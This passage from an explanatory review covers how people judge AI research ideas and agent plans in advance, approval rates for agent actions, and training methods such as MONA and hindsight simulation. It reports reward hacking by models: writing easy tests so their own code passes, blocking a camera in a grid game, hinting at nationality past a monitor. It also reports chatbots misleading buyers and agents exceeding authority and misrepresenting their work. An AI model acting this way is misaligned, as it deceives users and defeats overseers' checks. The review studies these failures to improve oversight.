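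The ideas came from the team's earlier study, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, in which expert reviewers scored the proposals without knowing who wrote them. The reviewers judged the AI-written ideas more novel than the human experts' ideas but slightly less feasible. After the experiments, 58 reviewers scored the papers and code, again without knowing where the ideas came from. The proposal reviews did not decide which ideas were carried out, so these data avoid the problem of selective labels.

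The table gives the average scores on a scale from 1 to 10.

| Measure | Experts' ideas, before | Experts' ideas, after | AI-written ideas, before | AI-written ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Reviewers' expectations of the experts' ideas were almost exactly right on average, except in the overall score. They expected the AI-written ideas to be more effective than the experts' ideas, but the AI-written ideas scored lower once researchers had tried them. Scores for the AI-written ideas fell significantly more than scores for the experts' ideas on all four measures.

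It is less clear that the AI-written ideas ended up worse than the experts' ideas. None of the final differences is statistically significant when each idea counts once. Some become significant when each of the 181 reviews counts separately, but four or five reviews of the same project are not independent evidence about whether AI or experts produce better ideas.

Reviewers also had trouble ranking the ideas within each group. Most of the correlations between scores given before and after the experiments were weak, and the correlation for excitement about the AI-written ideas was moderately negative. A correlation based on 24 ideas is imprecise, but a funder who had used these reviews to choose among the AI-written ideas would probably have gained little from them.

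The overall score of the experts' ideas also fell, so the second group of reviewers may have been stricter. But greater strictness should have lowered the scores of both sets of ideas, so it does not explain why the AI's ideas fell further. Si and colleagues also had not picked the ideas with the best reviews, a choice that would have made some later drop in scores likely. Researchers spent about 20% more time on the experts' ideas (113 hours against 94), but reviewers gave the two sets nearly equal scores for code quality and for how faithfully the project followed the original idea.

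Some outcomes are missing because only 43 of the 66 researchers finished. One project stopped because its idea was too vague to carry out, and the other researchers who dropped out did so for personal reasons.

### What reviewers missed in the proposals

Reviewers of the proposals often assumed the method would work. One wrote that an AI-written idea would be exciting enough to publish if the experiments showed significant improvements. Another called the result "pretty hard to predict" and said the project might become a solid paper or teach nobody anything. Such scores partly describe how good a project would be if it succeeded. However, the reviewers also gave a separate score for expected effectiveness, which was 1.9 points too high for the AI-written ideas.

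After the experiments, almost all reviewers considered how well the method had performed. They also noticed problems that the first reviewers had almost entirely overlooked, such as missing comparisons with existing methods, heavy computing requirements and results that might not apply elsewhere. A reviewer could probably have foreseen some of these, especially the computing requirements, from the proposal. Seeing the finished experiments gave reviewers the results, but it also seems to have made them look harder at the whole project.

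Some AI-written proposals appealed to reviewers because they promised work that the researchers who carried them out did not do. One planned to have native speakers of different languages rate a model's answers, which a reviewer thought could be a major contribution. The researcher assigned the idea used a cheaper language model rating instead, and a later reviewer criticised the lack of human ratings. Researchers made this kind of change to six AI-written ideas and to none of the experts' ideas. These changes explain only a small part of the fall in scores, because the AI-written ideas' scores still fell significantly more than the experts' when Si and colleagues left out those six.

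Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024 and is far weaker than current models, so the experiment is poor evidence about how good AI-written ideas are today. It is better evidence about the reviewers, who overrated the AI-written proposals as a group despite being experts in the field. But it covers only 43 projects on one narrow topic, and reviewers may do better in fields where proposals contain more evidence, such as pilot results.

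### Choosing the better of two ideas

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) asked 25 NLP experts which of two methods performs better on a given set of tests. This question leaves less room for disagreement about what counts as good than a score out of ten does. The methods and results came from published papers, so each question had a known answer. The experts worked in groups of five, one group for each of five topics, and judged 45 pairs in total, spending an average of nine minutes on each.

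The experts' majority vote was right for 48.9% of the pairs, about what coin tosses would achieve. With only 45 pairs, the true figure could be anywhere from about 35% to 63%. The experts also disagreed a lot. An individual's answer matched the group's majority 75% of the time, compared with 69% for five people tossing coins. Accuracy rose to 60% when Wen and colleagues kept only the most accurate expert on each topic, but they identified those experts from the same pairs, so much of the improvement may be luck.

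The experts often chose the worse method because it was more mathematically complex. With the research proposals, too, features that made an idea look impressive were a poor guide to whether it worked.

Wen and colleagues trained a version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs and let it search older papers. It was right for 64.4% of the experts' 45 pairs and 77% of the full set of 1,585. The experts' pairs were therefore probably unusually hard. The model beat the experts by only seven pairs, so the 77% is much stronger evidence that the outcomes are partly predictable.

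Without this training, the models scored about 50%. Wen and colleagues asked each model twice, with the two ideas in opposite orders, and counted inconsistent answers as wrong. Random guessing would score 25% under this method, so these models may have had some skill.

Published papers leave out many ideas that failed, which is another form of selective labels, so Wen and colleagues also tested the trained model on 33 unpublished comparisons from the project that tested ideas by carrying them out. It judged 21 of them correctly (63.6%). That is promising, but random guessing would do at least this well about 8% of the time.

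The models in this study are now old, but similar work has continued. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) trains models on pairs of ideas from public leaderboards. Such a model could help decide which experiments to run first, or provide a reward for training other models to propose better ideas.

### Six everyday tasks

Some AI agents show users a plan and ask whether to go ahead, so users have to judge the plan's consequences before it is carried out. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) reports an experiment in which 248 people recruited online worked with an agent on six tasks, such as exchanging currency and booking flights. The agent, based on OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, wrote a numbered plan and then turned each main step into one action in a simulated environment.

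He and colleagues randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group could edit the plan, another could check and correct each action as the agent carried it out, a third could do both, and the fourth could do neither. Everyone said whether they trusted the plan to give a correct result. Participants earned a small bonus for each good plan and each correct result.

The second and third columns of the table describe the 63 people who could not intervene at all. The last column describes the 61 who could edit the plan but not the actions.

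| Task and quality of the original plan | Trusted the plan | Correct results, no intervention | Correct results, plan edited by participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency exchanges (flawed) | 89% | 0% | 10% |
| Credit card payment (flawed) | 79% | 78% | 66% |
| Television repair booking (flawed) | 90% | 44% | 36% |
| Alarms (good) | 94% | 95% | 75% |
| Flights (good) | 87% | 98% | 92% |
| Trip to Japan (good) | 81% | 6% | 3% |

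On average, 86% of participants trusted each flawed plan and 87% trusted each good one, so trust barely depended on the quality of the plan. He and colleagues suggest that people trusted the flawed plans because the plans were clearly organised and covered most of what the task required. One participant wrote, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)."

The participants were asked about the result, so the plan's quality is an imperfect standard for judging their trust. The credit card plan had a flaw but usually worked, so most people who trusted it were right. The trip plan was good, but the agent then tended to choose an itinerary that broke the user's instructions. Still, trust matched the results little better than it matched the plans' quality. Trust ranged only from 79% to 94%, while the share of correct results ranged from 0% to 98%.

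Editing the plans did more harm than good. The currency plan put both exchanges into one step, so the agent carried out only one. Splitting the step would have fixed this, but only about one in nine of the participants who could edit the plan got a correct result. The average quality of the repair plan and all three good plans fell. The alarm plan fell from 5 out of 5 to 4.3 in the group that could edit only the plan, so at least about one in six people in that group made it worse. The only statistically significant effects of editing on results were the improvement in the currency task and the decline in the alarm task.

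Checking the agent's actions helped more with the trip to Japan. About 23% of the people who could check them got a correct result, compared with 5% of the others, because they could see which itinerary the agent had chosen, which the plan did not show. Even when the final plan was good, only about two-thirds of the results were correct, mostly because the agent entered wrong details or failed to produce a usable action. Someone who approves a plan in advance therefore has to judge whether it makes sense and predict how well the agent will follow it.

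Across all six tasks, 54% of the results were correct when people could not intervene, 47% when they could edit only the plan, 53% when they could correct only the actions and 56% when they could do both. These differences were not statistically significant. Taking part in planning made the work more mentally demanding and left people less confident in the plans.

The experiment may underestimate how well a careful user could judge a plan. The participants had little at stake, since the bonus was only £0.05 for each good plan or correct result. The flaw in the currency plan also depended on the software's rule of one action per step, which they had just learned in a tutorial. Someone reviewing a plan for a system they run every day would know much more. The agent was also weak by current standards. A better agent would write fewer flawed plans, but the remaining flaws might be harder to see.

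### A world simple enough to check

People can judge plans quite well when they can work out the consequences in their heads. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners*, showed 30 participants plans for a robot that moves balls between rooms with two grippers. Some plans came from a traditional planning program that was always right. Others came from OpenAI's GPT-4o, and half of the GPT-4o plans were correct. Participants accepted or rejected each plan before learning whether it was correct.

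Participants correctly judged 88% of the traditional program's plans and 76% of the language model's. Each participant saw one correct and one incorrect plan from the language model. If they accepted its correct plans as often as the traditional program's, they must have rejected about 64% of the incorrect ones, which is much better than in the everyday tasks. In the robot's world, a reader can check each step against a few fixed rules, and nothing unexpected happens when the robot follows the plan.

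Participants' accuracy rose from 76% to 88% when the language model's plans came with explanations. Chen and colleagues wrote these explanations themselves, and in them they told participants whether the plan was correct and what was wrong with it. They conclude that explanations help, but it is surprising that participants who had been told the answer still made the wrong decision about 12% of the time.

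In another version, participants could choose a line of the plan and have the model rewrite everything after it. Their decisions were right 69% of the time and they reported slightly more trust in the planner, but neither change was statistically significant. Chen and colleagues suggest that people may have assumed the revision had fixed the plan and so checked it less carefully, although the same model had written both the original and the revision.

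### Agents that browse and write code

Recent agents do longer and more varied work, and it is harder to tell from a plan where they will go wrong. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, studied Magentic-UI, a Microsoft system that operates a web browser. Users can edit its plan before it starts, take over the browser and approve actions that cannot be undone. In the first of three small studies, 12 employees of a large technology company used Magentic-UI for tasks such as finding every tuna appetizer on a recipe website.

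Despite these controls, the final result was wrong in 1 of 9 attempts to order a pizza, 5 of 10 attempts to find the recipes and 10 of 12 attempts to compare the prices of aquarium passes. In most of the failed recipe searches, the agent had not scrolled down to the list of appetizers. A plan to search the website and save the recipes would still have looked sensible.

The other two studies asked people to find errors in work the agent had already finished. When participants accepted a wrong answer, they often said that the agent had followed a "reasonable" process. Displays that emphasised the overall process made this worse. A new design that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster but did not make them meaningfully more accurate, and they were more confident when they missed an error. Each study had only 12 participants, so these comparisons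 are imprecise.

Waiting for the result helps mainly when the result makes the mistake visible. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed Python programming tasks with an agent that sometimes wrote faulty code. They readily noticed faults that made an automatic check fail, but when faulty code passed the checks, they often missed the problem and remained highly confident. An overseer who judges results afterwards can therefore make much the same mistake as one who approves a plausible but faulty plan.

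In *Scaling Human-AI Coding Collaboration Requires a Governable Consensus Layer* (2026), ten experienced researchers and developers made 60 decisions about changes that coding agents had proposed, using relevant evidence collected for them. They never approved an unsafe change or raised a serious false alarm. This suggests that people can make these decisions well when someone has already found the relevant evidence, but the study used few cases, and finding that evidence is often the hardest part of a real review.

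An agent also may not follow the plan that a person approved. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), an analysis of user-reported problems, includes cases of agents failing while carrying out tasks, exceeding their authority and misrepresenting what they had done. These problems may not be visible in the plan.

### What a high acceptance rate leaves out

AI companies can easily count how often users approve an AI's requests. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of single-step requests in Claude Code, up slightly from the 93% it reported earlier. It suggests that such a high rate means many users click without reading. That may be true, but the rate alone is not enough to establish it, because most of the requests are probably harmless.

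Let r be the share of requests that are dangerous, s the share of dangerous requests that a user refuses, and f the share of harmless requests that the user refuses. The acceptance rate is then

1 − [rs + (1 − r)f].

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 10 are dangerous, and that two users each refuse 30.

| User | Dangerous requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Acceptance rate |
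|---|---|---|---|
| Reads every request | 10 | 20 | 97% |
| Refuses 30 at random | 0.3 on average | 29.7 on average | 97% |

If 1% of requests are dangerous, a perfect reviewer would accept the other 99%. When dangerous requests are rare, the acceptance rate depends almost entirely on how people treat harmless ones. In this example, a user who went from catching none of the dangerous requests to catching all of them would lower their acceptance rate by only one percentage point.

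Anthropic tested whether users pay attention to permission requests in a study of 1,053 paid software testers. Partway through each session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Approving the request never ran the command, but anyone could tell from its text what it would have done. Researchers could therefore judge the testers' decisions without running the command, although this method works only for actions with obvious consequences.

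The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than someone whose files were at risk. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more other requests. Low stakes alone do not explain this decline, which fits Anthropic's view that people gradually stop reading.

An automated check that Anthropic was about to make the default blocked 89% of the same commands. That figure means little without the rate of false refusals, since a check that blocked everything would score 100%. In an earlier Anthropic test, the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by the company's employees. It also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user authorised. Anthropic acknowledged that for someone who reviews every action carefully, switching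 to the automated check is "arguably a regression".

Real use showed the same pattern as the test, but the evidence is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users chose which mode to work in, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

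Knowing about the risks does not seem to make people review an agent's actions more carefully. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one kind of action, such as running destructive commands or reading secret files, without close review. The figure was 70% among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents and 43% among those who did not. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear about more problems and approve more requests.

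Developers who carefully review the code an AI agent writes may still approve its actions without close review. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers. The difference was not statistically significant. However, developers who inspected a line-by-line comparison of the old and new code were less likely to approve four of the seven kinds of action without close review. The developers were volunteers reporting their own behavior, so the percentages may not apply to developers in general.

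Some users who approve everything supervise the agent in another way. The Decoder, citing Anthropic's data, reports that new users of Claude Code let the agent run without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, and this share passes 40% after roughly 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, at about 9% of steps compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each step in advance to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. This may be sensible for changes that are easy to undo, but it offers little protection against permanent deletions.

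The 39% rejection rate for whole plans is equally hard to interpret. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) reports that developers often revise a plan with the agent before it starts. Users could also be rejecting good plans about as often as bad ones, much as the participants in the everyday tasks trusted both equally. Anthropic has not reported what the rejected plans would have done. Running a random sample of them on copies of the users' projects would give at least a partial answer.

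## Training AI on approval given before the outcome is known

An overseer can use forecasts of an action's consequences to train an AI system, as well as to decide whether it may carry out a particular plan. In reinforcement learning, a system tries many actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn a high reward. If the overseer sets the reward by judging each action in advance, the system learns to take actions that look promising to the overseer. An overseer who repeatedly approves the same kind of bad plan during training therefore teaches the system to produce such plans, whereas a user who wrongly approves a plan at work lets through only that one.

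The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed "approval-directed agents" in 2014. Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction* defines such an agent as one that picks the action a that maximizes V(a), which is how good the human operator would consider a after reflection. A goal-directed agent tries to maximize a utility function U, a formal measure of what it should achieve. In chess, a goal-directed agent looks for moves that win, while an approval-directed agent looks for moves that its operator would consider good, so it will miss a winning move that the operator would mistake for a blunder. But it also has no reason to pursue a badly specified goal by means that its operator would reject.

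The ratings have to reflect how bad a mistake would be, not only which action is best. Suppose an agent thinks a command has a 1% chance of deleting a database, and its operator knows whether it will. The agent can run the command now or make a backup first. If the operator rates the best action 1 and the other 0, the agent expects 0.99 for running the command now and 0.01 for making the backup, so it runs the command. If the operator instead rates deleting the database −1,000 and making an unnecessary backup 0.9, the expected rating for running the command now is about −9, so the agent makes the backup.

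### Two ways to credit an action

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) turned this idea into a training method called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA). They wanted to prevent reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want. They focused mainly on hacks that take several steps, such as covering a camera and then doing something the camera was there to catch.

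Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with its own reward and all the rewards that follow. If rᵢ is the reward at step i, the credit for the action at that step is, on average,

rᵢ + γrᵢ₊₁ + γ²rᵢ₊₂ + …,

where γ is a number up to 1 that can make later rewards count for less. Covering the camera earns nothing itself, but training credits it with the rewards that it makes possible. Under MONA, the credit is

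rᵢ + Aᵢ,

where Aᵢ is the overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be later. The optimization is "myopic" because later rewards do not count, and the approval is "non-myopic" because the overseer looks ahead. An agent trained this way can still carry out long plans, but training encourages only the steps that the overseer expects to help.

Process supervision, which rates each step of an AI's work instead of only the final result, was already common. It does not prevent multi-step hacks by itself, because if training also credits a step with later rewards, the agent learns to take steps that look good and set up a high reward at the end. In their main experiments, Farquhar and colleagues gave ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA the same rewards for each step, so any difference between them came from whether training passed later rewards back to earlier steps.

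### An example with easy and thorough tests

In one experiment, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. One of the problems was to determine whether a triangle with sides x, y and z is isosceles, meaning at least two sides are equal. Each test gave three lengths and the correct answer.

The model could write thorough tests that include both kinds of triangle, or easy tests in which every triangle is isosceles and the correct answer is always "true". An AI rater checked whether each test was valid and correct, but not whether the tests covered the whole problem, so both sets would get full marks. The marks for the tests counted a tenth as much as the share of tests the program passed. The score also fell by 0.002 for each character of code.

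A program that always answers "true" passes all ten easy tests and is only 43 characters long, while a correct program needs about 65. The rewards below are calculated with γ set to 1 and without the small adjustments for the number and format of the tests.

| | Easy tests | Thorough tests |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for the tests | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Reward for the program | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Credit for writing the tests, ordinary reinforcement learning | 1.01 | 0.97 |
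| Credit for writing the tests, MONA | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the easy tests, even when the model could have written the correct program. The advantage is much larger on a hard problem. If the model's honest program passed only seven of the thorough tests, its reward would fall by another 0.3, but the easy tests would still be trivial to pass.

MONA gives easy and thorough tests the same credit, so training does not push the model towards either. The model writes thorough tests only if it already tends to, or if the overseer foresees that they will lead to better programs and gives them extra approval. Once the model has written them, MONA rewards it for passing them, and the simplest way to do that is usually to solve the problem.

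The model could also cheat in a single step by writing a program that recognises the ten test cases and returns stored answers. MONA does not prevent this, but in the experiment the penalty for long programs discouraged it.

### Results in three settings

Farquhar and colleagues trained Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on 649 programming problems, with ten runs for each method. Gemini could already program well, so they told it to act as a "bad programmer" to leave room for improvement. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write easy tests and earned a higher reward than with MONA. But its programs did worse on 10 to 20 separate tests for each problem that the model had no part in writing. During MONA training, the model also sometimes tried easy tests, but it did not learn to prefer them.

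In another experiment, Gemini summarised loan applications and then decided on each loan from its summary alone, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers invented the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, whereas the applicant's finances predicted it only 70% of the time. The model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning conveyed nationality indirectly and scored better than the finances alone would allow. The model trained with MONA scored roughly 70%, the most it could without using nationality.

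The third setting, Camera Dropbox, is a game on a grid, usually four squares by four. The agent should push one box into a hole, at which point a camera detects the box and ends the game. If the agent first blocks the camera with a box, it can push two boxes into the hole. The agent earns 1 point for each box and loses 0.01 for each move. A game lasts at most 50 moves, so the extra box always adds more points than the agent loses on the moves needed to get it.

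*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives the final rates from the MONA team's released data. The agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning cheated in 91.5% of games and played as intended in 7.7%. The agent trained with MONA and exact forecasts from the overseer never cheated and played as intended in 99.9% of games.

The researchers designed these small settings to make cheating possible and easy to recognise, and two of them have only two steps. The results are good evidence that the method removes the incentive it is meant to remove, but weak evidence of how useful a MONA-trained agent would be in long, realistic tasks.

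### How good the overseer's forecasts must be

MONA can stop an agent from learning a bad strategy even when the overseer would not recognise it as bad. In the programming experiment, the rater gave easy and thorough tests the same marks, so it could not have detected the cheating, but the model still did not learn to cheat. The overseer must still recognise which steps are useful, because the agent receives no other guidance about the future. In Camera Dropbox, an agent that looked only one move ahead and received no approval did not learn to solve the task reliably.

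Farquhar and colleagues tested imperfect foresight by adding random errors to the forecasts in this game. The largest errors they describe had a standard deviation of 0.9, almost as much as the reward for pushing a box into the hole. Larger errors made the one-move agent less likely to play as intended. The agent performed better when they also credited each move with the rewards of the next few moves, and some settings worked well without cheating even when the errors were large. But very inaccurate approval led to more cheating than no approval at all.

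An inaccurate forecast can therefore do two kinds of damage. If the overseer underrates a useful step, the agent does not learn to take it. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that top players first thought was a mistake and later considered brilliant. An agent trained with MONA would probably never have learned to play it. This is the training equivalent of a false refusal, and it makes the agent less capable.

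If the overseer wrongly approves a harmful step, training rewards the agent for taking it. Training also makes such errors more likely to matter, because the agent learns to repeat the actions that the overseer rates highest. Suppose an agent tries 100 actions that are all worth nothing, and the overseer's forecasts of their value have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The highest forecast will be about 2.5 on average, so the agent learns to repeat an action that the overseer has badly overrated, even though the overseer's errors average about zero across all 100 actions.

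The overseer's errors may not be random either. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a MONA-trained agent has an incentive to influence its overseer, for example by persuading a human overseer that an action will turn out well. Letting the agent explain its actions may improve the overseer's forecasts, but it may also let the agent mislead the overseer.

Overrating every action by the same amount does less damage than ranking the actions wrongly, because it leaves their order unchanged. MONA therefore depends more on the overseer's ability to tell better actions from worse ones (discrimination) than on how accurate the ratings themselves are (calibration). An overseer who exaggerates the differences between actions could still cause harm, because the forecast might then outweigh an immediate reward that should have decided the choice.

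Farquhar and colleagues also prove that MONA can improve on an expert. If the overseer correctly forecasts the reward the expert would go on to earn after each possible action, and training works perfectly, the agent picks the action with the highest sum of immediate reward and forecast expert reward. That sum is at least as high as the sum for the expert's own choice, so an agent that chooses this way at every step does at least as well as the expert. However, the proof requires exact forecasts and measures success by the specified reward.

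MONA's developers could not prove that it prevents multi-step hacks. The overseer will approve a step that sets up a hack if the step happens to look useful for another reason. Making an agent more short-sighted can also raise its reward. In one decision problem they constructed, an agent looking one step ahead earns 91 points and one looking two steps ahead loses 91. They argue that finding a hack by accident is much less dangerous than training an agent to search for one, which is plausible but hard to quantify.

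The size of each step also matters, because an agent could do serious damage during a large step before the overseer rates anything. Farquhar and colleagues recommend making each step no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately. For a highly capable agent, those steps may have to be very small.

### When approval depends on results

If the overseer waits for the final result to improve the ratings, and sets Aᵢ equal to the later rewards, MONA assigns the same credit as ordinary reinforcement learning. In the triangle example, the easy tests would again earn 1.01 and the thorough tests 0.97.

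Using a simulation does not necessarily solve the problem. In a version of the loan experiment, a copy of the model made the decision from the agent's summary, and the approval the agent received depended on whether that decision was correct. The copy did not learn during training, so the two could not develop a code together. The agent still learned to write more or less favourable summaries depending on nationality, and the copy responded to the tone.

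Farquhar and colleagues describe six ways to produce approval and rank them roughly from safest to least safe.

| Basis for approval | Main drawback |
|---|---|
| The overseer's forecast, assuming the overseer would finish the task | Limits the agent to plans that the overseer could carry out |
| The overseer's forecast, assuming the agent would finish the task | The overseer may misjudge the action |
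| A forecast by someone more capable, such as a research team or prediction market | The forecaster may expect a hack to succeed without reporting it |
| A simulation in which the overseer finishes the task | The agent may steer the overseer into completing a hack |
| A simulation in which the agent finishes the task | Rewards any hack that works in the simulation |
| The actual result | Same as ordinary reinforcement learning |

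They expect that the overseer's forecast of how useful an action will be to the agent will be the right choice in many cases. Using this forecast allows more than the safest option does, because judging a plan is usually easier than devising and executing one.

Better forecasts are not always safer, because approval based on an accurate forecast of a flawed measure rewards the agent for exploiting the flaw. In the prediction market, traders betting on the reward for a loan decision may notice a hidden reference to nationality in the summary and correctly predict a high reward. The overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why the traders liked it. An overseer who learns from the same measure could gradually develop this problem too, coming to approve easy tests because they tend to precede high scores.

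Heath began testing different kinds of approval in Camera Dropbox in March 2026. The study compared exact forecasts, forecasts with random errors, systematically wrong forecasts, and approval from statistical models trained on examples of play. The models estimated the probability that a move was part of intended play and the probability that it was part of cheating. The approval was the difference between the two.

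In the best run with a trained overseer, the agent never cheated, but it played as intended in only 11.9% of games and presumably failed the task in the rest. Heath attributes this to too little training. The run lasted 1,536 moves, enough for only about 30 full-length games, whereas the original experiments used around a million. An agent that can barely push a box into a hole has little opportunity to cheat, so the absence of cheating is weak evidence of safety. Most results also come from a single run.

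The trained overseer learned from examples that showed which games involved cheating, an advantage that MONA is supposed to make unnecessary. A more relevant test would use an overseer that had learned only what useful play looks like, and would train the agent long enough to become good at the game.

### Rating advice after simulated consequences

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposes nearly the opposite of MONA. Its method, Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation, shows evaluators the likely consequences of an AI's advice before they rate it. It is an alternative to the usual form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a chatbot's answers straight away. A shopper who rates a chatbot before using the product is rating an expected benefit, and the chatbot can raise that expectation by exaggerating.

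The two kinds of rating can be written as averages of the same benefit U over different beliefs about the world:

foresight value = E[U], using the evaluator's beliefs after the conversation

hindsight value = E[U], using a simulator's beliefs about the world

The chatbot's words can change the evaluator's beliefs, but they cannot change the simulator's model of the product if the simulator does not treat the chatbot's claims as evidence. An inaccurate simulator will still cause errors, but the chatbot cannot make them more favourable to itself through its claims.

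In the main test, a chatbot advised a customer who needed a product with a particular feature at the lowest price. The customer could choose one of three products or buy nothing. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product without the feature scored −1. Otherwise, the score was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. In one case, the customer wanted a television with 8K resolution. Two of the televisions had it, at $1,438 and $1,860. The third cost $1,010, and its resolution was not specified. The chatbot trained on immediate ratings said that the cheapest television had 8K resolution, and the customer bought it. The chatbot trained with simulated hindsight recommended the $1,438 television, which scores 1, while the $1,860 television would have scored 0.77.

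Liang and colleagues used a larger language model as the customer, the evaluator and the simulator during training. When they trained a small model, Llama-2-7B, on immediate ratings with a standard algorithm, its average satisfaction rating rose to 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but the average benefit to the customer was −0.71. With simulated hindsight, the rating was 0.41 and the benefit was 0.18. When the small model simulated the consequences itself, the benefit was still 0.12, so the method did not depend on a very good simulator.

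They then tested two versions of another model, Llama-3-8B, with 200 people. Each participant received a product requirement, consulted one of the chatbots and decided whether to buy. Participants rated the chatbot from 1 to 5 immediately, and again after buyers had learned whether the product met the requirement.

| Chatbot trained on | Immediate rating | Rating after the outcome | Average benefit | Regret rate |
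|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Simulated hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

People were almost equally satisfied with the two chatbots at first, although one had given much worse advice. Their immediate ratings correlated significantly with the benefit they received from one chatbot, but not from the chatbot trained on immediate ratings. How accurately people forecast therefore seems to depend partly on the AI they are judging. They may judge honest advice reasonably well but misjudge advice from an AI that was rewarded in training for sounding good.

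The participants could not check the chatbot's claims before they decided, and they were not spending their own money. Real shoppers could often do better by reading the product's specifications. The "immediate ratings" used in training also came from an AI evaluator, so the study does not directly show what happens when a chatbot learns from people. In a separate test, the AI evaluator preferred the same shop as most human participants in all ten scenarios, which is encouraging, though the sample is small.

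Hindsight helps only with consequences that the evaluator sees. In one case, a chatbot trained with simulated hindsight mentioned only a $950 dishwasher, although another suitable one cost $770. The simulation showed customers only what they had bought, so they had no reason to mark the chatbot down. The evaluator also misses harm that appears after the simulated period. Liang and colleagues prove that the resulting error shrinks as the period gets longer, but they assume that later consequences count for less and less.

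Farquhar and colleagues object that hindsight can reward multi-step hacks, as happened in the simulated loan decisions. They prefer to keep foresight and address misleading individual answers in other ways, such as giving overseers better tools. The disagreement depends largely on whether an AI can more easily corrupt the forecast or the measured outcome. A chatbot can easily mislead a shopper about a television but cannot change its resolution, so hindsight works well in the shop. In the programming experiment, the model wrote the tests that measured its own success, so seeing the test results would have made the overseer's ratings worse.

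### Objections to training on foresight

If an agent takes small steps, its overseer can correct many mistaken approvals at the next step. This should reduce the risk that a long training run produces an agent that pleases its overseer and achieves nothing. Suppose an agent is booking a restaurant table and the overseer carelessly approves a click on "Menu". The next page has no booking form, so the overseer approves going back and then clicking "Book". The agent may learn to waste some clicks, but it should still get the table. The overseer can only correct a mistake after seeing where the step led, and only if the agent can undo it, so the overseer has to be right the first time about payments and deletions.

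Defenders of MONA also argue that a person is easier to fool about the result of a project lasting weeks than about a single step. That is probably true when the overseer can understand each step separately. But an overseer could approve every step of a harmful plan if each one looked harmless. MONA protects against this by giving the agent no extra reward in training for putting such a plan together.

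Even an overseer who can tell which actions are good can benefit from an agent that proposes them. Many people can recognise a good solution that they could not have found themselves, and an agent can propose far more options than an overseer could. In the programming experiment, MONA training improved the model's programs even though the rater was the same basic model. Two details weaken this evidence, however, since only the programmer was instructed to perform badly and the model also learned from running its programs.

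MONA usually lowers the reward that companies measure, which gives them a reason not to use it. In 2025 Farquhar and colleagues themselves advised against using it for the systems of the time, which they considered too weak to do much harm. They recommended better monitoring instead, but warned against using a monitor's verdicts as a reward in ordinary reinforcement learning, because the agent may learn to evade the monitor. AI agents have become much more capable since then, so their advice against using MONA may already be out of date.

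A more basic doubt concerns agents that already have long-term goals. As Farquhar and colleagues note, Richard Ngo argued in 2020 that a model trained to be short-sighted might still learn to plan ahead. Such a model could take a step that commits it to a later hack even though training never rewarded it for doing so. Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA removes only the incentive that reinforcement learning creates, and that a model might pursue hacks for other reasons. Their experiments do not show how likely this is, because they tested whether training would teach a model to cheat, not what a model already inclined to cheat would do.

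## What the cases share and what they imply for approving AI plans in advance

In each of these cases, something revealed outcomes that the people making the predictions would not ordinarily have seen.

| Case | Who predicts | Outcomes that usually stay hidden | What revealed them | Direction of error | Discrimination | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychiatric detention | Psychiatrists and officials | What detained patients would do if released | Court-ordered transfers and releases | Too much harm predicted | None to modest | Only on released patients |
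| Bail | Judges | What detained defendants would do if released | Differences between lenient and strict judges | Both ways | Weak for most judges, better for about a tenth | Only on released defendants |
| Emergency medicine | Doctors | What a test would have found | Later heart attacks and deaths, and shifts that tested more | Both ways | Moderate | Test results and some missed heart attacks |
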